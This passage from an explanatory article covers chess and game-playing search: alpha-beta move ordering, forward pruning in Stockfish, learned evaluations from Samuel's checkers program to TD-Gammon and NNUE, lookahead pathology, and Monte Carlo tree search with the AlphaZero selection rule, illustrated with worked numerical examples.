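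Programs also order moves by rules of thumb. Many chess programs try captures first, since a capture often changes the material balance, which dominates the evaluation. They also try "killer moves", which are moves that recently caused a cutoff in a similar position. If the opponent can answer one move by taking the program's queen, the same capture will probably refute other moves that leave the queen where it is. Plaat credits Barbara Liskov with first describing this method. Jonathan Schaeffer's history heuristic extends it by counting how often each move, identified by its starting and finishing squares, has caused a cutoff anywhere in the tree.

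A program with good move ordering can also reduce the work of searching later moves. After finding that C is worth 5, it only needs to check whether A or B is worth more than 5. It therefore searches them with alpha at 5 and beta at 6, leaving no whole number in between. This *null window* causes more cutoffs, but the search shows only whether a move is worth more than 5. If it is, the program has to search the move again with a wider window to find its value. Otherwise, it goes on to the next move. Plaat reports that null windows reduced the number of leaves by around 20% in tournament-quality programs.

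Move order doesn't change the value that alpha-beta finds. If a rule of thumb puts a bad move first, the program takes longer but gets the same value as plain minimax searching to the same depth.

### Cuts that can be wrong

Even at its best, alpha-beta does about 35 times as much work to search two plies deeper. To go much deeper, a program has to use forward pruning, which skips moves that look bad without proof that they are irrelevant. A crude version keeps only the k most promising moves in each position. Cohen-Solal (2026), in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games*, points out that this, unlike alpha-beta, can remove optimal strategies. In the example tree, a program that kept only two moves and judged C the least promising would discard C, the best move, and play A for a value of 4.

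Many early programs pruned in this way because computers were slow. According to Plaat, fixed rules based on how the board looked missed too many tactics, and chess programmers switched to examining all legal moves once they had enough computing power. Later programs became selective again, but often used a shallow search to decide what to skip.

In *null-move pruning*, for example, suppose the opponent can already hold the program to 6 elsewhere, so beta is 6, and the program reaches a position that it evaluates at 9 on its own turn. Before trying its moves, it simulates passing, which lets the opponent move twice, and searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. If the value is still at least 6, a real move would presumably do at least as well. The opponent would therefore avoid this position, so the program stops searching it. The pseudo-code in *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008)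 uses a depth reduction of 2 and a null window around beta, because the search only has to determine whether the value reaches beta.

The argument fails if passing would be better than any legal move. Chess players call this *zugzwang*, and it is common in endings with only kings and pawns, where a king may have to give up a vital square that it could hold if the rules allowed a pass. In these positions, the program can wrongly reject a good line for the opponent.

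*Late move reductions* are less drastic. The program searches the first few moves in a position to the normal depth and the later ones to a smaller depth. If a later move does unexpectedly well, the program searches it again more deeply. It can still miss a strong move whose benefit appears only beyond the reduced depth.

Programs also use part of the time they save for *extensions*, which search some moves more deeply than the rest. Checks are an obvious candidate because they leave few legal replies. A *singular extension* searches a move more deeply when it seems much better than all the alternatives, because a great deal depends on whether it really works. Plaat credits this idea to the team behind Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue.

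### From Deep Blue to Stockfish

IBM put Deep Blue's speed in 1997 at about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion positions at three minutes per move. With 35 moves per position, plain minimax could look only six plies ahead, even on Deep Blue's special hardware. Alpha-beta's cutoffs could extend that to twelve plies if the moves were perfectly ordered.

Stockfish is free and open-source, and it runs on ordinary processors. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) lists the release build of version 19 under 5 September 2026. Stockfish's release announcement reports a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18, which corresponds to an expected score of about 56% against it. The announcement highlights a new evaluation network but no new search method, so the documentation for earlier versions probably still outlines the search well.

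The source code of a 2025 version of Stockfish contains nearly all the techniques described above. The program uses negamax with alpha-beta and iterative deepening. It starts each round with a narrow window around the earlier score and widens the window if the result falls outside it. It searches most later moves with a null window. When the depth runs out, it keeps searching captures and a few other forcing moves until the position is quiet enough for its neural network to evaluate.

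The same code cuts aggressively. With 12 plies left to search, its null-move test uses a search at least nine plies shallower. It skips the test if the side to move has only a king and pawns, because zugzwang is a particular danger then. With 16 or more plies left, it confirms a cutoff with a second search that restricts null moves. With four plies left, it normally drops the remaining quiet moves after trying nine moves, or after 19 if the side to move has improved its position since its previous turn. With eight plies left, the limit of nine rises to 33. A move dropped in one round of iterative deepening can therefore return in a later round, when more plies remain below that position.

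For singular extensions, the program sets aside the move it expects to be best and searches the others to about half the depth. If they all score well below the expected move, it searches that move up to three plies deeper.

As a result, "depth" no longer means that the program has examined everything up to that depth. Stockfish's developers measured how many positions each version examined from the start of a game. For version 17:

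| Nominal depth | Positions examined | Average growth per ply |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 197 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 3,634 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 631,058 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 6,276,969 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 422,735,554 | 1.5 |

Raising the number in the last column to the power of the depth gives the position count. If every position had 20 moves, as at the start of a game, alpha-beta would need to evaluate at least 15,999 leaves to determine the value of a six-ply search. Version 17 finished its "depth 6" after 197 positions, so it cannot have done a full six-ply search of this kind.

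This also makes depth a poor way to compare engines. Version 10 searched about 338 times as many positions as version 17 to reach depth 49, but version 17 skipped far more. Playing strength is a better measure. In matches against version 17, version 14 needed about six times as much thinking time to play as well in fast games, and about 16 times as much in slower ones. These figures also reflect improvements to the evaluation, so they don't isolate the effect of better pruning.

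The cuts do cause mistakes. According to its documentation, Stockfish misses some short checkmates until it reaches a high nominal depth, although plain minimax would find them at a lower one. A mate in five moves takes nine plies, and plain minimax is certain to find it if it has time to reach depth 9. But by the documentation's estimate, plain minimax could realistically reach only depth 8 or perhaps 10, even at millions of positions a second. The developers accept occasional misses so that the program can search much deeper in most positions. They cannot prove that a new pruning rule is safe, so they test it by running games between versions of the program, typically tens of thousands, and looking for a gain in Elo.

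More speed still helps, and Stockfish 18 could examine over 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware. But its developers say it is stronger than any human even on old or low-end machines. In one benchmark on a desktop processor, a development version of Stockfish 17 examined about 1.3 million positions a second, less than a hundredth of Deep Blue's speed. Newell and Simon's doubts about relying on speed alone look more reasonable than they did in 1997, because so much now depends on which positions a program examines and how well it evaluates them.

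Minimax can extend one line at a time instead of searching in rounds of increasing depth. Cohen-Solal describes *Unbounded Minimax*, which repeatedly adds one move to the line that currently looks best for both sides. In the example tree, it would first extend the line through C to the leaf worth 5. If the next ply reduced that leaf's value to 3, C would also be worth 3, and A, at 4, would become the best move. The program would then extend A's line. This method can follow promising lines very deep, but it may neglect a good move that the evaluation function underrates at first. Athénan, a program built around it, won 57 gold medals in six years at the Computer Olympiad, a competition for game-playing programs.

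## How learned evaluations replace the moves a program cannot examine

However a program selects its lines, each one ends at a leaf, where an evaluation function assigns a score. That score stands in for every continuation below the leaf. A program with a perfect evaluation could look one ply ahead and play the move with the highest score, while a program that could follow every line to the end of the game would need no evaluation. Real programs have imperfect evaluations and limited searches, so a better evaluation can make up for a shallower search, and a bad one can lead even a deep search to the wrong move. In the minimax example, move C was worth 5 because of a single leaf. If the true value of that leaf were 1, A would be the better move, but the program would still play C.

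### From points to winning chances

Shannon's weighted sum scores a position in pawns, such as the 4 in the earlier example, but it does not estimate how often White wins from that position.

Stockfish's developers settle this for their own program by counting results. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records how they fitted a curve to 109 million positions from 2 million games between versions of nearly equal strength. With rounded parameters, the curve is

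P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/0.2))

where x is the score that Stockfish displays and e is about 2.718. Putting −x in place of x gives the chance of losing, and the rest is the chance of a draw.

| Displayed score | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.0% |
| 1.5 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 0.0% |

These parameters apply when 58 of the original 78 points of material remain, for example after the players exchange queens and one pawn each. They also apply only to Stockfish playing itself; two beginners would draw level positions far less often. The developers chose the scale so that a score of 1 means an even chance of winning, and they have to recalibrate it as the program changes. After the September 2026 update, a position that used to show 0.78 shows about 1.00, although the program plays the same moves.

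A neural network can output a probability directly if its last step converts any number y to a value between 0 and 1, for example with 1/(1 + e^(−y)). With this formula, y = 0 becomes 50% and y = 2 becomes 88%.

### Samuel's checkers program

Shannon guessed the weights in his evaluation. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a program that adjusted its own weights. Its evaluation was much like Shannon's, a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, and the program used 16 of them at a time.

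Samuel's program needed a way to check its scores, but it had only the same doubtful formula to check them with. Samuel reasoned that the formula matters less the further ahead the program looks, so a score backed up from several moves later should be more reliable than one from the formula alone. Suppose the program scores its position at 4, and on its next turn lookahead gives 9. The difference, which Samuel called delta, is +5. The first score was probably too low, so the program should give more weight to features that counted in its favour and less to those that counted against it.

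The program tracked how well the sign of each feature's contribution agreed with the sign of delta. It gave the largest weight to the feature with the strongest agreement and proportionately smaller weights to the others. After every move, the program gave a mark to the feature with the weakest agreement. When a feature had eight marks, the program replaced it with the next one on the reserve list.

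Agreement between successive scores is not enough to show that an evaluation is good, because one that scored every position zero would never produce a delta, the difference between those scores. Samuel therefore set one term by hand, the advantage in pieces, and did not let the program change it. He noted that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose all one's pieces.

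Samuel trained his program by playing two copies, Alpha and Beta, against each other. Alpha changed its weights during play, while Beta kept its weights fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. After Alpha had lost about three games, the program set the leading weight in Alpha's formula to zero, in case small adjustments had led it into a dead end.

Samuel reported that a checkers program could learn to play better than its author in eight to ten hours of machine time. The program scored positions with a weighted sum of features, which is limited because each feature counts the same whatever else is on the board. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel replaced the sum with tables that scored combinations of features. He judged the tables much superior, but the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

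### Learning from later estimates

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a general method out of learning from the difference between successive predictions, and named it *temporal-difference* (TD) learning. Let V_t be the estimated value of the position at time t. After the next move, the program changes its weights by

Δw = α × (V_(t+1) − V_t) × [∇V_t + λ∇V_(t−1) + λ²∇V_(t−2) + …]

Here α is a small number that sets the step size. ∇V_t lists how much V_t would change per unit of change in each weight. For a weighted sum, that is the list of feature values. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces V_(t+1).

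Take an evaluation with two features, whose weights are 0.20 and 0.10, and let α = 0.1. The program has just moved from the second position below to the third:

| Position | Features | Estimate before | After, with λ = 0 | After, with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Second | 2, 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Third | 3, 1 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The estimate rose by 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. With λ = 0, the weights change by 0.1 × 0.20 × (2, 1) = (0.04, 0.02), to 0.24 and 0.12. With λ = 0.5, the bracket is (2, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (2.5, 1.5), so the weights rise to 0.25 and 0.13. Either way, the second position's estimate moves towards 0.70, but the third position's estimate also rises because it uses the same weights. Samuel met a related problem when his program at first compared a new score with an old one calculated before the latest change of weights, and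 the weights began to oscillate.

Learning from final results is the special case λ = 1. Over a whole game, the corrections that reach position k then add up to

(V_(k+1) − V_k) + (V_(k+2) − V_(k+1)) + … + (z − V_f) = z − V_k

where z is the result and V_f the last estimate. Everything in between cancels, as long as the weights change little during the game, and each position moves towards the final result.

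Final results are unaffected by errors in the evaluation, but they are noisy. If White wins 60% of games from some position and loses the rest, each game supplies a 1 or a 0, and estimating the win rate with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 600 games. A late blunder also mislabels every good position before it. Estimates from a move or two later vary much less, but early in training they are mostly wrong. Intermediate values of λ compromise between the two.

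### TD-Gammon

Backgammon was a natural test for a learned evaluation because deep search is impractical in the game. Each turn begins with one of 21 combinations of two dice, and each combination allows about 20 legal moves, so the tree grows by a factor of several hundred per ply. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described a neural network that learned to evaluate backgammon positions by playing against itself.

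The network's four outputs estimated the chances of White or Black winning either an ordinary game or a "gammon", which counts double. If the outputs for White were 45% and 15%, and those for Black 30% and 10%, White's expected score would be 0.45 + 2 × 0.15 − 0.30 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.25 points. After rolling the dice, the program evaluated every position it could reach and chose the best one for the side to move.

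The weights started out random, and so did the play. Early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of turns, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. After a few thousand games the network had picked up elementary tactics such as hitting exposed pieces. A version that received only the raw board position reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. That equalled Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from games by human experts. Adding Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input made TD-Gammon much stronger than any previous program:

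| Version | Games against leading players | Net loss | Loss per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | 13 points | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 38 | 7 points | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | 1 point | 0.03 |

The samples are small for a game with dice, so the trend in the last column is weak evidence at best. Version 2.0 also added a two-ply search, so the evaluation was not the only improvement. Better evidence comes from analysis of individual moves. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, studied dozens of the program's games and concluded that it evaluated positions far better than he did. Human experts also changed a standard opening after the program rated an alternative higher.

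Woolsey found the program weaker in technical positions where a person could calculate the answer. Tesauro expected that one more ply of search would remove many of its endgame errors.

TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but choosing between good moves required much finer distinctions. Tesauro explained that the candidate positions come from the same position and look alike, so the network makes nearly the same error on each. If it overrates two moves by 0.10 and 0.11 points, and one is actually 0.03 points better, it still ranks that move higher.

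Tesauro also thought that backgammon made learning easier. The dice lead the program into varied positions even when it always plays the move it rates highest, and they help bring every game to an end. They also make the true value of a position change smoothly as the pieces move. In chess, the true value can only be a win, a draw or a loss, and moving one piece can change it from one to another. Tesauro suggested adding randomness to the training games for games like chess.

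### Learning from a deeper search

A third source of training values is the program's own search, or another program's. The trainer searches a position to some depth, records the score, and adjusts the network to give roughly that score without searching. Samuel's delta already used backed-up scores in this way. Cohen-Solal describes how Athénan, the program built on Unbounded Minimax, plays against itself and learns after each game from the values computed during its searches.

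Stockfish adopted this kind of training in August 2020. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained its first network on scores from moderately deep searches of millions of positions. *Chess AI* (2021) describes such a network as a search depth multiplier. If a network could reproduce an eight-ply search exactly, a program that used it at the end of a ten-ply search would play as if it had searched 18 plies. No network is that accurate, because a small formula cannot calculate every exchange of pieces, but even an approximation has the effect of a deeper search and takes very little computation per move.

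Stockfish's training data now comes largely from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines Monte Carlo tree search with a far larger network than Stockfish's. Stockfish 18 learned from over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, and for version 19 the developers used hundreds of billions, all rescored with a strong Leela network. There is little published guidance on building such datasets, and *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) describes the available advice as vague and unexplained.

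### A network fast enough for alpha-beta

An alpha-beta program evaluates so many positions that a large network would slow it severely. In 2018 Yu Nasu, who worked on shogi (Japanese chess), proposed the *efficiently updatable neural network*, or NNUE. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points out that such a network only has to be better than the hand-written evaluation and not much slower, and need not match AlphaZero's.

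The first Stockfish network took two lists of inputs, one for each king. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) gives the length of each list as 41,024, or 64 × 641. Nearly all inputs stand for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and there is a white rook on a1". An input is 1 if the combination is on the board and 0 if it isn't. At most 30 inputs in each list are 1, because there are at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

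The first layer turns each list into 256 numbers. Since the inputs are only 0 or 1, the program can add up the weights of the entries that are 1, which takes at most 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions. Multiplying everything out would take 41,024 × 256, or about 10.5 million, multiplications. The program can also keep the sums from the previous position. If the rook moves from a1 to d1, it subtracts the 256 weights for "king g1, rook a1" and adds the 256 for "king g1, rook d1", which takes 512 operations per list. A capture changes three entries instead of two. A king move changes every entry in that king's list, so the program has to recompute that list's 256 sums from scratch.

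This works because each position in the lookahead differs from the one before by a single move, and the program can restore the old sums when it steps back. The remaining layers are small. They reduce the 512 numbers to 32, then to another 32, and finally to one score. This takes about 17,000 multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in large batches.

cp4space put Stockfish's speed at about 100 million positions a second with the hand-written evaluation and 50 million with the network, compared with 40,000 for Leela. Halving the speed was well worth it. In 60,000 fast games against the old evaluation, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points. The developers removed the hand-written evaluation altogether in version 16.1.

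The same version introduced a second, smaller network to save time on positions that were easy to judge. Stockfish 19 dropped it because it had performed poorly in some of those positions. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) describes the addition of "threat inputs" to the main network, which record which pieces attack squares occupied by other pieces. The earlier inputs related each piece only to a king, so the network had to derive such attacks from separate entries.

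A change from August 2026 shows how closely the developers have to balance speed against accuracy. They had found a faster way to train the network, but the new network ran more slowly, because fewer of its intermediate numbers were zero and the program could skip less of the arithmetic. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) gives these results against the old network:

| Limit on thinking | Games | Won | Lost | Approximate Elo difference |
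|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short time | 376,800 | 97,403 | 98,082 | −0.6 |
| Equal number of positions | 22,812 | 6,130 | 5,891 | +3.6 |
| Very long time | 71,720 | 18,989 | 18,641 | +1.7 |

The new network played better than the old one when both examined the same number of positions. It was also slower, which cancelled the advantage in games with short time limits, but in very long games its greater accuracy outweighed the lost speed. The developers accepted the new network, though they were unsure why it benefited from more thinking time.

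As it searches, Stockfish 18 also uses the patterns it finds to correct its evaluations. This resembles Samuel's delta, but the corrections change the network's output, not its weights.

### Trouble just past the last ply

An evaluation that is reasonable on average can still be wrong about the position where the search stops. Suppose a program plays White, looks four plies ahead and counts only material. White has a king on g1, a bishop on a7 and pawns on e4, f3, g2 and h2. Black has a king on c7, a knight on f6 and pawns on b6, d6, g7 and h7. The material is level, but the bishop is trapped. Black will move the king to b7 and win the bishop, and White can get at most the pawn on b6 in return.

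| First move | Line within four plies | Score at the end | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| King to f1 | 1. Kf1 Kb7 2. Bxb6 Kxb6 | −2 | Nothing more to lose at once |
| Pawn to e5 | 1. e5 dxe5 2. Kf1 Kb7 | −1 | 3. Bxb6 Kxb6, for a total of −3 |

The pawn move attacks the knight, so Black spends a turn capturing the pawn. That delays the loss of the bishop from the fourth ply to the sixth, beyond the program's search depth. The program therefore gives up a pawn to save a bishop that it will lose anyway. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and chess master, named this the *horizon effect*. Searching two plies deeper would reveal the loss here, but in a position with more delaying moves, the loss can still fall beyond the new depth.

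A simpler version occurs when the search stops in the middle of an exchange. The queen that took a defended pawn, in the earlier example, looked a pawn ahead until Black recaptured. The standard remedy is *quiescence search*. At the end of the normal search, the program keeps examining captures until none is worth making. For the player to move, the value of position s is

q(s) = the larger of e(s) and the best −q(s′) after any capture

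where e(s) is the ordinary evaluation. After the queen takes the pawn, Black can stop with a score of −1 or take the queen for a score of 8. So q is 8 for Black and −8 for White, and the program rejects the capture. Including e(s) in the choice matters, because a player doesn't have to capture anything. The tree stays small, since most positions have few captures.

Samuel's program normally looked three plies ahead, but it continued if the last move was a capture, the next move could be one, or one side could offer an exchange. Beyond the fifth ply, it continued only while captures were available, up to 20 plies. Samuel wanted to evaluate only what Alan Turing had called "dead" positions, where no capture or exchange was imminent.

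Quiescence search does not detect that the bishop is lost. After 1. e5 dxe5 2. Kf1 Kb7, White is to move and the only captures lose material, so the program returns e(s), which is −1. This assumes White has a quiet move that preserves the score. A player can usually move an attacked bishop to safety, but this one has no safe square. The assumption resembles the one behind null-move pruning and fails for a similar reason.

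### Choosing the leaf with the luckiest error

Errors in an evaluation do not simply average out, because the program picks the highest score. Suppose 30 moves are equally good, and the evaluation of each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Any one score is right on average. The highest of the 30, however, is too high by about 2σ on average:

| Equally good moves | Average error of the highest score |
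|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 30 | 2.04σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

This does no harm if the moves are equal. But suppose there is one sound move worth 0 and 30 bad moves worth −1. The program evaluates the sound move correctly, but its evaluations of the bad moves have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the highest-scoring bad move gets about +0.02, so the program will choose a bad move about half the time, even though its evaluation of a typical bad move is correct to within half a pawn.

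The opponent's choices bias the value downward instead, because minimax assumes the opponent picks the lowest score. With 30 moves and 30 replies to each, all equally good and with independent errors, the value at the top of the tree is about 1.2σ too low.

Errors do much less harm when the moves share them, and Tesauro made a similar point about TD-Gammon. If σ is 0.1, the highest of 30 scores is overrated relative to the rest by about 0.2 when the errors are independent, but by only about 0.065 when the errors of any two moves have a correlation of 0.9. The benefit is smaller when a search compares leaves from very different lines, because those positions are less alike and share less of their error.

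One defence is to distrust a high score that has appeared only recently. Cohen-Solal describes a "safe decision" rule for Unbounded Minimax, under which the program plays the move it selected most often during the search, even if another move has the highest value at the end. Such a move has kept its good score while the program examined more of the positions that follow it.

### When looking deeper makes decisions worse

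Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently found that minimax can make evaluation errors worse as it carries values up the tree. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) recounts that the discovery came out of attempts to explain why backed-up values are more reliable than direct evaluations.

A small model shows how this can happen. Every position has two legal moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. The values of neighbouring positions are independent, and the share of won positions is the same at every level, so that share must be 61.8%. The evaluation is wrong on 10% of leaves, and its errors are also independent.

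One ply above the leaves, there are three cases:

| True situation | Share of positions | Chance of a wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| Both moves lose | 38.2% | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| One move wins | 47.2% | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| Both moves win | 14.6% | 0.1² = 1% |

The weighted average error is 11.7%, already higher than the 10% at the leaves. Most of it comes from the first row, where a single mistaken leaf is enough to make a lost position look won. Repeating the calculation gives 14.1% after two plies, 16.0% after three and 19.3% after four, so searching deeper makes the program's judgment of who is winning less reliable.

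Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, proved that searching deeper can leave a program choosing at random because all its moves tie for the top score. Nau assumed that every position has b legal moves and that no line ends within the search. He also assumed that the evaluation gives any position the highest possible score with probability at least c, and that the scores of other positions at the same depth can reduce this probability by at most a factor of p. If c/p exceeds a threshold that depends on b, the chance that all the moves tie approaches 1 as the search gets deeper. The threshold is 0.38 for two legal moves and about 0.07 for 35, and it falls towards zero as b grows.

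Nau also tested two artificial games by simulation. In both, the players take turns dividing a board into b strips and discarding all but one, until a single square remains and its value decides the winner. In a P-game, which Judea Pearl had invented, each square gets its value at random. In an N-game, every move in the tree is randomly assigned +1 or −1, and a square's value depends on the sum of the numbers on the moves leading to it, so boards one move apart tend to be similar in strength. Nau evaluated a board by the proportion of remaining squares that favoured a player.

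Nau generated 3,200 games for each setting and measured how often the program chose a winning move over a losing one, with seven plies left to play:

| Search depth | P-game, b = 2 | P-game, b = 5 | N-game, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 76.9% | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

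In the P-game with five moves per turn, deeper search brought the program's performance close to chance, until it could look far enough ahead to determine the result. In the N-game, deeper search improved performance. Both games used the same rules and evaluation, so the difference came from how the values were arranged on the board.

Evaluations usually become more accurate near the end of a game. Pearl calculated that, for a class of games of this kind, this improvement removes the problem only if the error falls by more than half with every extra ply.

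The usual reply is that leaf values in real games are not independent. Most chess moves change only two squares, and a player who is a rook ahead usually stays a rook ahead after the next move. Neighbouring leaves therefore tend to have similar values, as in the N-game. If 30 replies all lead to winning positions, a single misjudged leaf can still mislead the program, but a reply that refutes the move often shows up in several of the leaves below it.

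Chess games can also end early, and Pearl found that pathology disappeared when he added terminal positions at random throughout the tree. These positions act like checkmates and other traps, which a program can recognise without error and which a deeper search is more likely to find. Abramson (2013) tested this idea in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, using two evaluations in the same program. Deeper search made decisions worse with the evaluation that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognised them at various levels.

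Nau changed the backing-up rule instead. He treated each evaluation as an independent probability of winning and combined the probabilities, so that a position with several promising moves scored higher than a position with only one. On P-games this avoided the pathology and produced clearly better decisions. But in a tournament of 3,200 games against minimax, the new rule won only marginally more often, and on N-games its decisions were about as good as minimax's.

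*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises three factors that worsen lookahead pathology, in which deeper search leads to weaker play: many legal moves, little similarity between nearby positions, and an evaluation with few distinct values. Chess has many legal moves, but nearby positions are similar and current programs' evaluations have many distinct values, which fits the long record of stronger play from deeper search.

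The effect also occurs outside invented games. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) reports situations where lookahead hurt in two chess endgames, a modified version of kalah, and the sliding-tile 8-puzzle. The 8-puzzle has no opponent, so the effect can occur without alternating between the highest and lowest values. Choosing the best-looking option from unreliable estimates can be enough to cause it.

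## How learned move and value estimates guide Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax passes one leaf's score up the tree, so a single misjudged leaf can decide the move. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) instead averages the scores below each move. It grows its tree one leaf at a time and mostly explores the moves that have scored best so far. The method dates from 2006 and became known for its success in Go, where no one had written an evaluation function good enough for alpha-beta. Plaat, whose background was in minimax, recalls that MCTS skipped moves by design and still played Go much better.

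### Random games in place of an evaluation

A program can score a Go position using only the rules of the game. It plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records the winner, and repeats this many times. Each random game is a *playout*, and a player's score is the share of playouts that player wins.

Playouts estimate a position's value when both players move at random, which can differ from its value with good play, as it does for the empty board in noughts and crosses. These estimates are also noisy. If a player wins about half the playouts, the estimated win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points after 100 playouts and 0.5 after 10,000. A Go position has around 250 legal moves, so a program that gave each move 10,000 playouts would spend nearly all its time on bad ones.

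In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom combined playouts with a growing tree and gave the method its name. Each pass through the tree, or *simulation*, has four steps:

1. **Select.** From the current position, the program picks a move by a fixed rule, then a reply by the same rule from the opponent's side, and so on until it reaches a position outside the tree.
2. **Expand.** It adds that position to the tree as a new leaf.
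3. **Evaluate.** It scores the leaf, in Coulom's program with a playout.
4. **Back up.** It returns along the same line and updates the visit count and average result of every move on it, switching sides at each ply.

The moves inside the tree soon stop being random. The selection rule also chooses the opponent's replies, so the visits below a move gradually concentrate on the opponent's best reply, and the move's average value approaches its minimax value.

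Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári supplied the best-known selection rule in the same year. They treated each position as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a gambler has to divide coins between the machine that has paid best and machines that might turn out better. Their rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), picks the move with the highest value of

w + √(2 ln N / n)

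where w is the share of simulations through the move that ended in a win, n is the number of those simulations, and N is the total for all moves in the position. Take a position after 100 simulations:

| Move | Simulations n | Win share w | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| B | 30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| C | 10 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.36 |

The next simulation goes to C, which has the worst results but has been tried the least. If C keeps winning 40% of the time, its bonus shrinks, and after about 12 more simulations the rule selects B. The bonus of a move that isn't being chosen rises slowly as N grows, so the program never abandons a move for good. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of choosing a wrong move at the top of the tree approaches zero as the number of simulations increases, but a program may need far more simulations than it has time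 for.

### The AlphaZero rule

UCT has to try every legal move once, since the bonus is infinite when n is zero. In Go that uses up the first 250 or so simulations, and the same happens again in each position further down. A policy network can direct the first simulations to plausible moves, and a value network can score the leaf in a single step, with no playout. AlphaZero and its successors select the move with the highest value of

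Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q | The average value of the leaves reached through this move, from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), for the player choosing |
| P | The probability that the policy network gives the move |
| N | The number of visits so far to all moves in the position |
| n | The number of those visits that went to this move |
| c | A constant that sets the weight of exploration |

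(In AlphaZero itself, c grew slowly with the number of visits.) Suppose that c = 1.5 and that a position has had 16 visits, so √N = 4:

| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.33 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.5 × 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.30 | 0.60 |

C has the highest score, so the program selects it. The position after C is already in the tree from the earlier visit, so the program applies the rule again to choose a reply for the opponent. That reply leads to a new position, which the program adds as a leaf. The network takes this position as input and returns a probability for each legal move, which the program stores for later simulations. It also returns a value, say −0.5 from the first player's point of view.

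On the way back, C's visit count rises to 2 and its average becomes

Q = (1 × 0.30 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.10

N is now 17. The scores become 0.44 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.11 for C, and B is next.

### Playing the most visited move

If the search stopped at this point, the program would play A, which has 10 visits against 5 for B and 2 for C, even though B has a higher average. An average over five leaves can depend heavily on luck. One simulation earlier, C had the best average, based on a single leaf, and a program that chose by average would have played it. A high visit count is less likely to result from luck, because the move's average has to stay competitive as the search continues. The "safe decision" rule for Unbounded Minimax uses the same idea.

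If B really is better, more simulations will show it. Suppose the averages stayed at 0.10, 0.20 and −0.10 from here on. The rule would then divide the visits roughly like this:

| Total visits | A | B | C | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 10 | 5 | 2 | A |
| 82 | 40 | 40 | 2 | A or B |
| 800 | 208 | 580 | 12 | B |

The program follows the policy network's preference for A after a short search and the averages after a long one. Once it has played its move and seen the reply, it can keep the part of the tree below those two moves and continue searching from there.

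### Training the networks on the search

The visit counts are also training data. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with 800 simulations for each move. For every position in these games, it stored each move's share of the visits, π, and the result of the game, z, which is 1, 0 or −1 for the player to move. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − [π(A) ln P(A) + π(B) ln P(B) + …]

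where v is the network's value for the position. (A further term discourages very large weights.) The first part pulls v towards the result. The second part is smallest when the policy's probabilities equal the visit shares.

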